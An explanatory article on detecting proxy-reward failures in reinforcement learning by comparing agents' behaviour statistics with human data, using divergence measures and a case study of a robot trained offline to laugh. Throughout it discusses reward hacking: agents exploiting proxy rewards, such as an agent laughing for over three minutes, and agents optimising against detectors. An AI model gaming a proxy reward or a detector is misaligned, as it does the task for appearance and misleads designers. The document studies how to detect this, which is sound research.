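# Comparing agents' behaviour with human behaviour statistics to detect failures of a proxy reward

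## Proxy rewards and the idea of comparing an agent with people

Designers of software that learns by trial and error usually reward something they can measure in place of what they want. The software may then learn behaviour that scores well but that people find strange or unpleasant. One way to detect this is to collect the same statistics on how people and the software behave in the same setting, then compute how far apart they are. Researchers have tried versions of this on social robots, simulated traffic and chatbots. The method is appealing because it doesn't require designers to measure what they want, which is often impossible.

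### Learning from a reward

The training here is reinforcement learning. An agent (a robot, a simulated car, a chatbot) takes an action in some situation, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new situation. The reward is its only feedback, so nobody tells it which action is right. It repeats this many times and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over the long run. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as a function that gives every available action a probability in every situation.

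Training an agent through live interaction with people is difficult, because early policies are bad and people lose patience. *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents* (Hussain, Erzin and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses offline reinforcement learning to teach a robot when to laugh. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from recorded interactions without trying it out. The finished policy may therefore never have been used with a person by the time someone has to judge its quality.

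### Why designers reward a proxy

The true objective is what an agent's designers want it to achieve. For a robot that keeps someone company or tutors them, this might be a good conversation, which depends partly on listening well. Good listeners give backchannels, which are signals during another person's speech such as a nod, a laugh or an "uh-huh". No instrument directly measures whether a conversation was good, but researchers can estimate engagement, meaning how involved the user is, from signals such as gaze, replies or time spent. Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network*, counted moments of mutual gaze, prompt turn-taking and backchannels, and rewarded the robot according to how many fell within a 15-second window. That count is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the agent maximises in place of the true objective.

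The same substitution occurs wherever the objective is somebody's well-being. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a video recommender whose engineers care about users' well-being but use clicks or watch-time instead. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user of a deployed assistant would start a new session within six hours. They use its scores to choose among candidate versions of the assistant and do not train on the scores directly. Choosing by the score still favours whatever raises it, though presumably less strongly than training would.

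Engagement may be an imperfect proxy. *User Engagement in Visualization* (2026), a review of 243 research articles, warns that researchers have not validated many engagement measures against one another, that some aspects of engagement may be invisible to an observer, and that being engaged is not always good for the user. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for well-being, calls for follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, alongside established questionnaires on life satisfaction. These measures would be closer to the true objective, but they are slow, and a learning agent needs a reward at every step (Hussain and colleagues computed one forty times a second).

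### How a proxy comes apart from the objective

A proxy is usually a reasonable choice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers picture a range of ordinary behaviour and pick a quantity that correlates with the objective across that range. In ordinary conversation, for example, laughter and eye contact probably do correlate with enjoying the talk. But training searches for whatever scores well, including behaviour the designers did not have in mind. If the highest scores come from behaviour that people hardly ever show, the agent moves towards it, even though nobody has established that the proxy and the objective agree there. In the paper's traffic simulation, high average speed correlates with short journeys while cars drive roughly as people do, but no longer does once trained cars learn to block a slip road.

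*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy as compressing many features of behaviour into one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score alike. An agent under pressure to score highly will drift towards whichever is easier to produce. The survey offers this as a hypothesis, but it fits the engagement case well enough, because a count of events per window doesn't measure whether the events were welcome.

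The resulting failure is called reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives the usual short definition, which is that the agent does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it more precisely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value, but whose proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 by both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 by the proxy and 2 by the true reward. They prove that if the agent may adopt any policy, including random ones, practically every proxy is hackable. The exceptions are trivial, such as a reward that never varies or one that ranks all policies just as the true reward does.

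Because hackability alone does not separate good proxies from bad ones, Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, a known and tolerable way of behaving. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. Where the base policy imitates people, as in their traffic simulation, this amounts to doing worse than people would have done, which suggests that comparing an agent with people might be informative.

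Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in settings where the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated even for the fully trained agent, though less strongly than early in training. A positive correlation therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

### The comparison in four steps

The check itself is simple to describe.

1. Choose a behaviour statistic: a measured feature of behaviour whose distribution can be compared, such as how long each laugh lasts.
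2. Measure it in people, which gives a distribution (so many laughs under a second, so many between one and two, and so on).
3. Measure it in the agent, in situations as close as possible to those the people were in.
4. Compute a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

Hussain and colleagues took these steps with the laughing robot. They reasoned that a laugh lasting several minutes would be unnatural and make the user uncomfortable, so they compared the robot's laugh durations with those in the recordings. The reference behaviour, which the agent's behaviour is compared with, need not be raw human data. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation uses a standard model of human driving, and Pan and colleagues use a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible.

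Judging an agent by comparing its behaviour statistics with people's takes two inferences, and either can fail without the other. The first is from the statistic to the behaviour. For example, if a robot's laughs last about as long as people's, we infer that it laughs the way people do. This is wrong if the robot laughs at the wrong moments, such as in the middle of bad news. The second is from the behaviour to the true objective. If the agent behaves like a person, we infer that it does what its designers wanted. This is wrong if the people in the reference data did the job badly. An agent may also differ from people because it has found a better way to do the job, and then a high divergence is a false alarm. Better measurement helps only with the first inference, because the second requires knowing something about the true objective.

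### Five divergences, worked on one example

In an invented example, 90% of people's laughs are short and 10% are long, while the agent's laughs are split evenly between the two. The distribution over short and long laughs is $Q=(0.9,\,0.1)$ for people and $P=(0.5,\,0.5)$ for the agent. Logarithms are natural.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under one distribution, of the log-ratio of its probabilities to those of the other:

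$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here the KL divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9)+0.5\log(0.5/0.1)\approx 0.51$. Swapping the distributions gives about 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is also infinite if the agent does anything that has probability zero under the reference, which is a problem when the human sample is small.

Symmetric KL divergence removes the dependence on order by adding the two directions:

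$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\approx 0.51+0.37=0.88$$

Some authors take half of this, which would be 0.44.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, which is $(0.7,\,0.3)$ in the example:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)\approx 0.10$$

Because $M$ gives some probability to everything that either side does, the result is always finite. It never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

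The Hellinger divergence works with square roots of probabilities:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2\approx 0.11$$

This is strictly the squared Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues use and call the Hellinger distance. The distance itself is the square root, about 0.32.

Chi-squared divergence squares the gap between the two probabilities and divides by the probability in the reference:

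$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}=\frac{0.16}{0.9}+\frac{0.16}{0.1}\approx 1.78$$

The division makes chi-squared divergence much harsher than KL divergence on outcomes that are rare in the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference through the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's behaviour, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If long laughs make up only 1% of the human sample instead of 10%, and the agent stays as it was, KL divergence roughly triples, to 1.61. Chi-squared divergence goes from 1.78 to 24.25. An inequality in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) ties the two together:

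$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\le\log\left(1+\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)\right)$$

A small chi-squared divergence therefore forces a small KL divergence. The reverse does not hold.

All five measures are zero only when the distributions are identical, a property that Sason and Verdú (2015) derive for a large family of such measures in *f-Divergence Inequalities*. Their nonzero values are not comparable with one another, since the pair of distributions above gave values from 0.10 to 1.78. The same name can also refer to different formulas. Sason and Verdú define Jensen–Shannon divergence without the factor of one half, which turns 0.10 into 0.20, so a reported divergence is hard to interpret without its formula.

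### Action distributions and occupancy measures

Laugh duration is a statistic chosen by hand. One can also compare whole policies, in two ways that give quite different results.

The action distribution is the set of probabilities of an agent's actions in a given situation, written $\pi(a\mid s)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$ under policy $\pi$. The occupancy measure is how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, over a whole run:

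$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The last factor is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The number $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later times less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total equal 1.

Small differences in action distribution can add up to large differences in occupancy. For example, suppose an agent decides forty times a second whether to laugh. When silent, it starts a laugh with probability 0.001, and once laughing, it continues with probability 0.97. Its laughs last 0.8 seconds on average and fill about 3% of its time. If the probability of continuing rises to 0.999, the action distribution stays the same during silence and shifts by less than three percentage points during a laugh, a KL divergence of 0.03. But the average laugh now lasts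 25 seconds, and the agent spends half its time laughing.

The occupancy measure matters for a further reason. An agent's expected total reward, scaled by the same factor $1-\gamma$, is

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

for any reward $R$ that depends on the situation and the action. The proxy reward and the true one both enter by this sum, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, whatever the true reward is. Sameness of a single statistic carries no such guarantee.

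### Checking after training, or penalising during it

A divergence can be used to check a finished agent. Hussain and colleagues used theirs this way, as did Pan and colleagues, who computed divergences between trusted and unknown policies and tested whether bad policies scored higher. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses at random. AUROC doesn't require a threshold for deciding when a divergence is too high, but anyone using the check in practice would have to choose one.

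The other use is as a divergence penalty, a term subtracted from the reward in training when the policy departs from the reference behaviour. The agent then maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $D$ is some divergence, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures count. With action distributions this is easy to compute, because the agent's own probabilities are to hand. Occupancy measures are harder, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from that.

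In an early conversational example, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) used a KL penalty to keep a dialogue agent close to a pre-trained language model while it learned to draw positive responses from users. The agent's language stayed plausible and became more polite and cheerful. Such a penalty limits how far the agent drifts from the pre-trained model, while the reward determines the direction of the drift.

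Training an agent to match a human behaviour statistic makes that statistic less useful for detecting failures of the proxy reward. Pan and colleagues suggest putting a detector into the training objective, and note that the detector must then withstand the agent optimising against it. If the agent is trained to match human laugh durations, the training itself will make its durations look human, so they are much weaker evidence about the rest of its behaviour than they would be without that training.

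## A robot trained to laugh and the recordings it was compared with

The laughing robot comes from two 2019 papers by Hussain, Erzin, Sezgin and Yemez at Koç University in Istanbul. In *Speech Driven Backchannel Generation using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement*, they introduced a learning method, batch-DQN, and compared the laughs of two trained agents with people's. In *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation*, they gave the agent a short memory and looked at how often it laughed.

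In both studies, the agents took recorded speech as input and returned a yes or a no 40 times a second. A laugh here means an unbroken run of yeses, since no physical robot laughed in either study.

### Turning acted conversations into training data

The recordings come from IEMOCAP, a dataset designed to capture a wide range of emotional expression. Ten professional actors, in pairs of one man and one woman, performed 151 dialogues lasting about ten hours in total. They worked from three scripted plays and eight hypothetical scenes, and improvised some of the acting.

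Hussain and colleagues treat one actor in each dialogue as the robot and the other as the user. The robot actor's laughs are the actions, while the user actor's speech supplies the situation and their engagement supplies the reward. Swapping the roles gives a second set of data from the same dialogue, so the ten hours yield about three million steps of 25 milliseconds each.

At every step the agent receives 209 numbers that describe the user's last second of speech. The software computes them from 19 features of the sound. Thirteen describe its spectrum, and the other six are its intensity, its pitch, the confidence of the pitch estimate, and how fast each of those three is changing. The software summarises each feature over the second with 11 statistics, such as the mean and the range, which gives 19 × 11 = 209 numbers. These in effect describe the user's tone of voice, and the agent has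 no access to words or faces.

The 209 numbers also include nothing about the agent's own behaviour, so the agent cannot distinguish between having laughed for half a second and having laughed for three minutes.

### Connection events

The events that the reward counts come from a scheme by Rich, Ponsler and colleagues, who called them connection events. Their scheme has four kinds:

- directed gaze, when both people look at the same nearby object;
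- mutual facial gaze, when they look each other in the face;
- an adjacency pair, when one person takes a turn promptly after the other;
- a backchannel, which here includes laughs, smiles, nods and head-shakes.

Hussain and colleagues dropped directed gaze because the actors had no objects to look at. They then computed the pace of the remaining events over a 15-second window:

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{number of connection events in the window}}{15\ \text{seconds}}$$

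Six events in a window, for example, give a pace of 0.4 per second. The agent receives the current pace as its reward at every step and tries to maximise the total, with each step into the future counting 1% less than the one before. At 40 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one.

### Two ways of learning from recordings

Both agents learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in some situation is the discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. An agent with Q-values only has to compare two numbers at each step, one for laughing and one for staying quiet, and pick the action with the larger. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

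$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.99. A small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 25 units produces the Q-values, and training adjusts it until the two sides roughly agree on the recorded data.

The right-hand side contains the network's own estimates, including estimates for actions that nobody took in the recordings. If the estimate for one of those actions is too high by accident, taking the maximum selects it, and training passes the error back to earlier steps.

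Neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), an older method that serves as the baseline, uses the same network to make predictions and to compute their targets, so the targets change whenever the network does. Batch-DQN adapts the deep Q-network, an algorithm known for learning Atari games. It computes targets with a separate copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. It also keeps a small store of recorded steps, adding a step only if the recorded person took the action that the agent's current policy selects. Early in training, that policy often copies the recorded action. Later it mostly selects the action the agent rates highest, so the store gradually fills with steps in which the person acted as the agent would.

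Hussain and colleagues first compared the methods by the mean squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, measured on speakers who were not in the agents' training data. The gap was 0.057 for NFQ and 0.037 for batch-DQN, so batch-DQN's Q-values were more consistent with one another. This consistency is only weak evidence of how a user would respond to the robot's laughter.

### Estimating engagement without a user

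To estimate how much reward the agents would earn, the group used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from recordings of another. It works by reweighting. Stretches of conversation in which the actor happened to do what the agent would have done count heavily, and other stretches count for little. The weight of a stretch after $t+1$ steps is

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

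where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_b$ is the actor's. Nobody knows an actor's probability of laughing at a given moment, so Hussain and colleagues estimated it from similar moments elsewhere in the recordings. The value of the agent's policy is then

$$\hat V=\sum_{j}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\frac{\rho_t^{(j)}}{\sum_k\rho_t^{(k)}}\,r_t^{(j)}$$

where $j$ and $k$ run over the recorded stretches and $T$ is their length in steps.

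The agents always take the action with the higher Q-value, so a single disagreement would give a stretch a weight of zero. To avoid this, the evaluation treats each agent as taking its preferred action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

The weights become lopsided very quickly. Suppose the agent laughs with probability 0.9 at each step of a passage where actors laugh half the time. Each step at which the recorded actor laughs multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each silent step multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One second (40 steps) of laughing therefore outweighs one second of silence by a factor of about $10^{38}$. In practice, the estimate depends on the few recorded stretches that best match the agent's policy.

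The estimated values were 23.15 for the recorded actors, 24.32 for NFQ and 27.57 for batch-DQN. By these estimates, both agents were more engaging than the actors.

If the reward is the pace in events per second, dividing each of these values by the sum of the discount weights (91.9 over 250 steps) gives an average pace, and multiplying that by 15 gives events per window. This is about 3.8 events per window for the recorded people, 4.0 for NFQ and 4.5 for batch-DQN.

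That conversion depends on the length of the stretches, which the paper gives as 100 steps when describing the method and 250 when reporting the results. The 250 is probably right, because 100 would imply a much higher event rate than the recurrent paper's figure for the same recordings. The recurrent paper used 200 steps and put the recorded people at 21.47, which comes to 3.7 events per window. With 100 steps, 23.15 would come to 5.5 events.

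### How long the laughs lasted

To check whether the laughs were natural, Hussain and colleagues compared the durations for both agents with those in the dataset.

| | People | NFQ | Batch-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean laugh (s) | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Longest laugh (s) | 9.17 | 198.45 | 46.45 |
| Standard deviation (s) | 0.89 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| Symmetric KL divergence from people | – | 0.2890 | 0.1921 |

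NFQ's longest laugh lasted three minutes and eighteen seconds, about 22 times as long as the longest human laugh, and batch-DQN's longest was five times as long as the human one. This problem is hard to see in the averages, where NFQ's laughs were about a fifth longer than people's and batch-DQN's were a fifth shorter.

Laughs this long must have been rare. Assuming that the figures pool all of its laughs, NFQ must have produced at least 3,800 for the standard deviation to be as low as 3.18 when one laugh lasted 198.45 seconds. Batch-DQN must have produced at least 2,100. This rarity is why the KL values are so small despite a laugh of more than three minutes. Batch-DQN's standard deviation is only slightly above the human one, so a check of the mean and standard deviation alone would have missed its 46-second laugh.

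### How often the agents laughed

The agents arguably did worse on the frequency of laughter than on its duration. In the recurrent paper, Hussain and colleagues report that their agents chose to laugh more often than not. The actors laughed about 1.5% of the time.

With an average laugh of 0.95 seconds, laughing 1.5% of the time means roughly one laugh a minute. An agent that laughs more than half the time, in laughs of about a second, starts a new one every two seconds or so. The batch-DQN paper gives no such percentage for its agents, but says that both laughed more often than people. If they laughed anywhere near that much, their behaviour was bizarre even though their average laugh was about the right length. A table of durations can't detect this, because it contains nothing about the gaps between laughs.

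To fix this, the researchers converted the two Q-values into a probability of laughing and let the agent laugh only when that probability exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer laughs, so they could estimate engagement at every frequency from almost none to constant. At the best threshold for each, the agent with memory scored 30.7 (about 5.3 events per window) and an agent without memory scored 24.8 (about 4.3). The recorded people scored 21.47 (about 3.7).

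A threshold limits how often the agent laughs but doesn't directly limit how long. The recurrent paper has no table of durations, so it's unclear whether the thresholds eliminated the very long laughs. Someone also has to decide how much the agent should laugh. Choosing the frequency with the highest estimated engagement relies on the same proxy reward that caused the excess. They could instead choose the frequency at which people laugh, but then that frequency would no longer be an independent check.

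### Why laughing paid

Hussain and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward and found that its average was higher in the parts of the recordings that contained laughs. This could have happened in two ways, and it is unclear from the papers which one applies.

The robot's own laughs may count as connection events. The papers list laughs among the backchannels but do not specify whose. They describe the reward as the engagement of the user, which suggests counting only the user's laughs. But they also describe it as the engagement between the participant and the robot, and mutual gaze involves both of them anyway. If the robot's laughs count, each one adds an event to the window whatever the user does, which would raise the pace by 0.067 per second, on top of an average of about 0.25. Batch-DQN's estimated advantage over the recorded people was about 0.7 events per window, less than a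 single laugh would add, so credit for the robot's own laughs could account for all of it.

The other possibility is that the reward depends only on the user's behaviour, and laughing coincides with good moments without causing them. People laugh together, and they tend to laugh when a conversation is already lively, with plenty of eye contact and quick replies. An agent trained on recordings learns that reward is higher around laughs, but the recordings don't show what would have happened if the same actor had laughed during a dull moment. The speech features help the agent tell lively moments from dull ones, but they probably don't capture all of the mood.

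Both accounts explain frequent laughing better than they explain a three-minute laugh. The laugh probably lasts that long because the agent's input doesn't include its own past actions. As long as the user's voice keeps sounding like speech that goes with laughter, laughing keeps the higher Q-value, and nothing in the input reflects how long the laugh has lasted. The memory in the recurrent paper would not fix this, because it holds about two seconds of the user's speech and none of the agent's actions.

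Poor learning may also be partly to blame, at least for NFQ. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, trained six offline methods on 232 recorded steps from five people playing checkers with a robot. Only NFQ failed to converge. Its highest estimate, across its settings, of the total reward from the start of a game was 323.68, while the recorded games averaged −1.36. No policy could earn more than 100, because rewards in that study never exceed 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Chu and colleagues suspect the cause is the lack of a separate target network, which is also one of the differences between NFQ and batch-DQN in the laughter study.

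If the long laughs came purely from maximising the proxy, the agent that scored higher on the proxy should have had the longer laughs. Batch-DQN scored higher, but its laughs were closer to people's. With only two agents this is weak evidence, but it suggests that NFQ's three-minute laugh came from both a flawed reward and flawed learning. Reward hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues would also require the agents to do worse than the actors on the true objective, which nobody measured. A comparison with human durations flags the odd behaviour whether the reward or the training caused it, but doesn't show the designers which one to fix.

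### Why the value estimate missed the long laughs

Off-policy evaluation scored NFQ higher than the recorded people and did not indicate that NFQ would produce a three-minute laugh. This happened for several reasons, and a better estimator would remove only some of them.

The stretches were too short. At 25 milliseconds a step, a stretch of 250 steps lasts 6.25 seconds, less than the longest human laugh. The paper's other figure, 100 steps, would be 2.5 seconds. NFQ's longest laugh covers about 32 of the 250-step stretches. The estimate treats each one as a separate episode and scores it by what happened when an actor laughed for at most a few seconds.

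Longer stretches would not help, because the recordings contain no unbroken laugh as long as ten seconds. There are no data on how a partner reacts in the second minute of a laugh, and presumably that reaction is why such a laugh is a bad idea. This problem is not visible in the estimator's output, because the estimator divides by the total weight of all stretches and so returns an ordinary-looking number even when every stretch is a very poor match.

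The evaluation also scored a different policy from the one in the table of durations. The figure of 24.32 is for a version of NFQ that follows its preference with probability 0.9 at each step. That version breaks off a laugh after ten steps on average, which is a quarter of a second, and its chance of laughing without a break for 6.25 seconds is $0.9^{250}$, or about four in a trillion. The three-minute laugh must have come from the agent as trained, which always follows its preference.

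Comparing durations avoids these problems because it needs no partner. It requires only a sample of human laughs and the agent's decisions, which are easy to generate in any quantity. It can therefore flag behaviour whose consequences nobody has recorded. But it provides no information about consequences, so someone has to assume that a laugh far outside the human range is unwelcome. That assumption is hardly controversial for three minutes of laughter, though it would need evidence for a smaller departure.

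### What the recordings could not settle

No human participants rated these laughs. Hussain and colleagues did not test how long a laugh can last before it makes a user uncomfortable, though minutes of laughter surely would. Batch-DQN ranked above NFQ on KL divergence, but that does not show whether either was good enough to use. The group left trials with people to future work in both 2019 papers, and later ran one with a robot head in *Training socially engaging robots* (2022).

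The people in the recordings were also acting out emotional scenes, some of them scripted, so how long they laughed may depend on the scene. The sample is also small. There are ten hours of conversation between pairs of people, and each person laughs 1.5% of the time on average, for 0.95 seconds per laugh. That comes to about 1,100 laughs from ten people, which is enough to estimate the mean length but gives only a rough idea of how long the longest human laughs are.

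The group declined to train the agents to imitate the actors, because IEMOCAP was not made to show engaging conversation, yet it then used the actors' laugh durations as the standard. These choices are in some tension, but they are compatible if the actors laughed in a normal way at moments that weren't the best for engagement. In that case, though, the durations can be evidence about naturalness and not about engagement.

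### Later robots and avatars

Some later work rewards engagement with real users present. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, ran a small humanoid guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and over 1,400 encounters. At the start of each encounter the robot picked one of six speaking styles, combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. It learned separately from three rewards, with about 480 encounters for each:

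- a satisfaction rating of at least 6 out of 7 from the visitor;
- a conversation that ended with thanks or a farewell;
- a conversation of at least two exchanges, which they treat as a proxy for engagement.

When the reward was visitors' ratings, the robot used normal-speed, detailed speech in half of its encounters, and normal-speed, concise speech had the highest success rate (63.3%). When the reward was the engagement proxy, the robot used slow, concise speech most (42.4% of encounters), and fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate (59.8%). So the proxy seems to have led the robot towards unusual speeds rather than the normal speed that visitors' ratings favoured.

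But the differences under the engagement proxy are small. Normal, concise speech succeeded in 55.6% of 99 encounters and fast, detailed speech in 59.8% of 117, a gap that chance could easily produce. A more striking difference is that, although fast, detailed speech did best at keeping people talking, none of the eight conversations in which the robot tried it under the farewell reward ended with thanks or a goodbye.

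The robot in the mall could not have produced anything like a three-minute laugh, because it chose only once per encounter, from six styles that Song and colleagues had already tried and judged natural and safe. The laughing agents chose 40 times a second, so they could combine individually harmless decisions into behaviour that no designer had considered. Limiting an agent's choices prevents this without any comparison with people, as long as the designers can list acceptable behaviours in advance.

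Researchers who animate faces for conversation have often avoided using an engagement reward. In *Avatar Forcing*, Ki, Jang and colleagues (2026) built an avatar that reacts to a user's voice and expression. They write that an explicit reward is hard to define because even humans find the quality of such reactions hard to judge. They instead trained on pairs of examples, in which the preferred one was the recorded motion of a real person and the other came from a model that ignored the user. Human judges preferred the resulting avatar to the strongest competing system more than 80% of the time. *GLARE* (2026), a system for animating listeners, learns from labelled human reactions because reinforcement learning would require a reward that reflects people's judgement of what is appropriate. The system in *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction*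 (2026) learns from human feedback on the expressions themselves.

*GLARE* notes among its limitations that different listeners react to the same cue in different ways, at different times and with different intensity. Its evaluation nevertheless scores each generated reaction against the one reaction in the dataset, so an acceptable alternative counts as an error. Hussain and colleagues compared distributions, which does not penalise an agent for failing to laugh exactly when a particular actor did. Ki and colleagues found that recorded listeners tend to be stiff and much less expressive than recorded speakers, and that models trained on them become passive. An avatar with a low divergence from those listeners might therefore still be dull to talk to.

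## What a divergence registers and what it misses

The agent with the three-minute laugh had a symmetric KL divergence of only 0.29 from people, and the agent with the 46-second laugh had 0.19. Both values look low, but it isn't obvious how high a value should cause alarm, because the divergence depends on what the analyst counts, how they group the observations, how many human recordings they have and whose recordings they are.

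### Why a small value is weak evidence

An analyst extracts a behaviour statistic from some fuller record, such as everything the agent did in a conversation and everything its partner said. Write $X$ for the full record and $Y$ for the statistic, with $P$ for the agent and $Q$ for people. The data-processing inequality is

$$D(P_Y\,\|\,Q_Y)\le D(P_X\,\|\,Q_X)$$

so the divergence of the statistic never exceeds the divergence of the full behaviour. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give this result for KL divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) extends it to the f-divergences, a family that contains all five of the divergences worked out earlier. In words, transforming the data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. This remains true if the transformation involves chance, such as picking one laugh at random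 from each recording.

For KL divergence there is a formula for what the statistic leaves out:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X\|Q_X)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\|Q_Y)+\sum_y P_Y(y)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{X\mid Y=y}\,\|\,Q_{X\mid Y=y}\right)$$

The last term is the average remaining difference between the agent and people among records with the same value of the statistic. It is never negative, which proves the inequality for KL divergence, and it can be arbitrarily large. So a large divergence shows that the agent and people differ, as long as it isn't sampling noise, but a small one shows only that they are close on this statistic.

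### Counting laughs and counting seconds

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the agent's laughs lasts 198 seconds and the rest average 0.95 seconds, as people's do. We can sort the laughs into two bins, up to ten seconds and longer than ten seconds. No recorded human laugh lasted more than ten seconds, so the share of human laughs in the longer bin is zero and the KL divergence is infinite. We can make it finite by setting that share to 0.0005, which is roughly what we would get by adding half an observation to the empty bin in a sample of 1,000.

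If every laugh counts once, the divergence of the agent from people is

$$0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.9995}+0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.0005}\approx 0.0002$$

If every second of laughter counts once, the agent laughs for $999\times 0.95+198\approx 1{,}147$ seconds in total, and the long laugh takes up 17.3% of them. The divergence becomes

$$0.173\log\frac{0.173}{0.0005}+0.827\log\frac{0.827}{0.9995}\approx 0.85$$

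The agent's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the second result is over 4,000 times the first. Some of that gap comes from using 0.0005 for both units. If one human laugh in 2,000 lasted ten seconds, such laughs would make up about 0.5% of people's laughing time, and the second figure would fall to 0.45, which is still more than 2,000 times the first.

Counting laughs and counting seconds of laughter are both legitimate, and the divergence computed from either is a lower bound on the divergence between the full records. Counting laughs measures how often a laugh goes wrong, while counting seconds measures the share of laughter time taken up by laughs that go wrong. Counting seconds is better for finding rare but extreme behaviour.

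### How often the agent laughs, and when

The frequency of laughter, which a histogram of durations leaves out, needs its own comparison. If the agent laughs in half of all 25-millisecond steps and people in 1.5% of them, roughly as in the recurrent study, the divergence per step is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.015}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.985}\approx 1.41$$

An agent could have this divergence and still match people perfectly on duration. (Multiplying 1.41 by 40 to get a divergence per second would be a mistake, because neighbouring steps are nearly always the same.)

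An agent could also match people on both duration and frequency and still laugh at the wrong moments. Suppose half of a conversation is cheerful and half is sad. People laugh in 2.9% of the cheerful steps and 0.1% of the sad ones, and the agent does the reverse. Both laugh 1.5% of the time, so the divergence in frequency is zero, even though nearly all of the agent's laughter comes during the sad half.

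These are marginal comparisons, which pool all situations together. A conditional comparison computes the divergence between the agent's action distribution and people's in each situation, then averages the results. In the example, it gives 0.025 for cheerful steps and 0.070 for sad ones, or 0.048 on average. The average looks small because most steps contain no laughter from anyone. If the analyst takes only the steps with laughter and compares how they are split between the two halves of the conversation, the divergence is 3.1.

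Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use conditional comparisons to measure how far an assumed model of human behaviour is from actual human behaviour. One version takes the largest KL divergence over all situations and all rewards the person might have, and the other averages the divergence over the situations the person actually encounters. The first is more sensitive to a single situation where the model fits badly, but estimating it requires human data from every situation, including rare ones.

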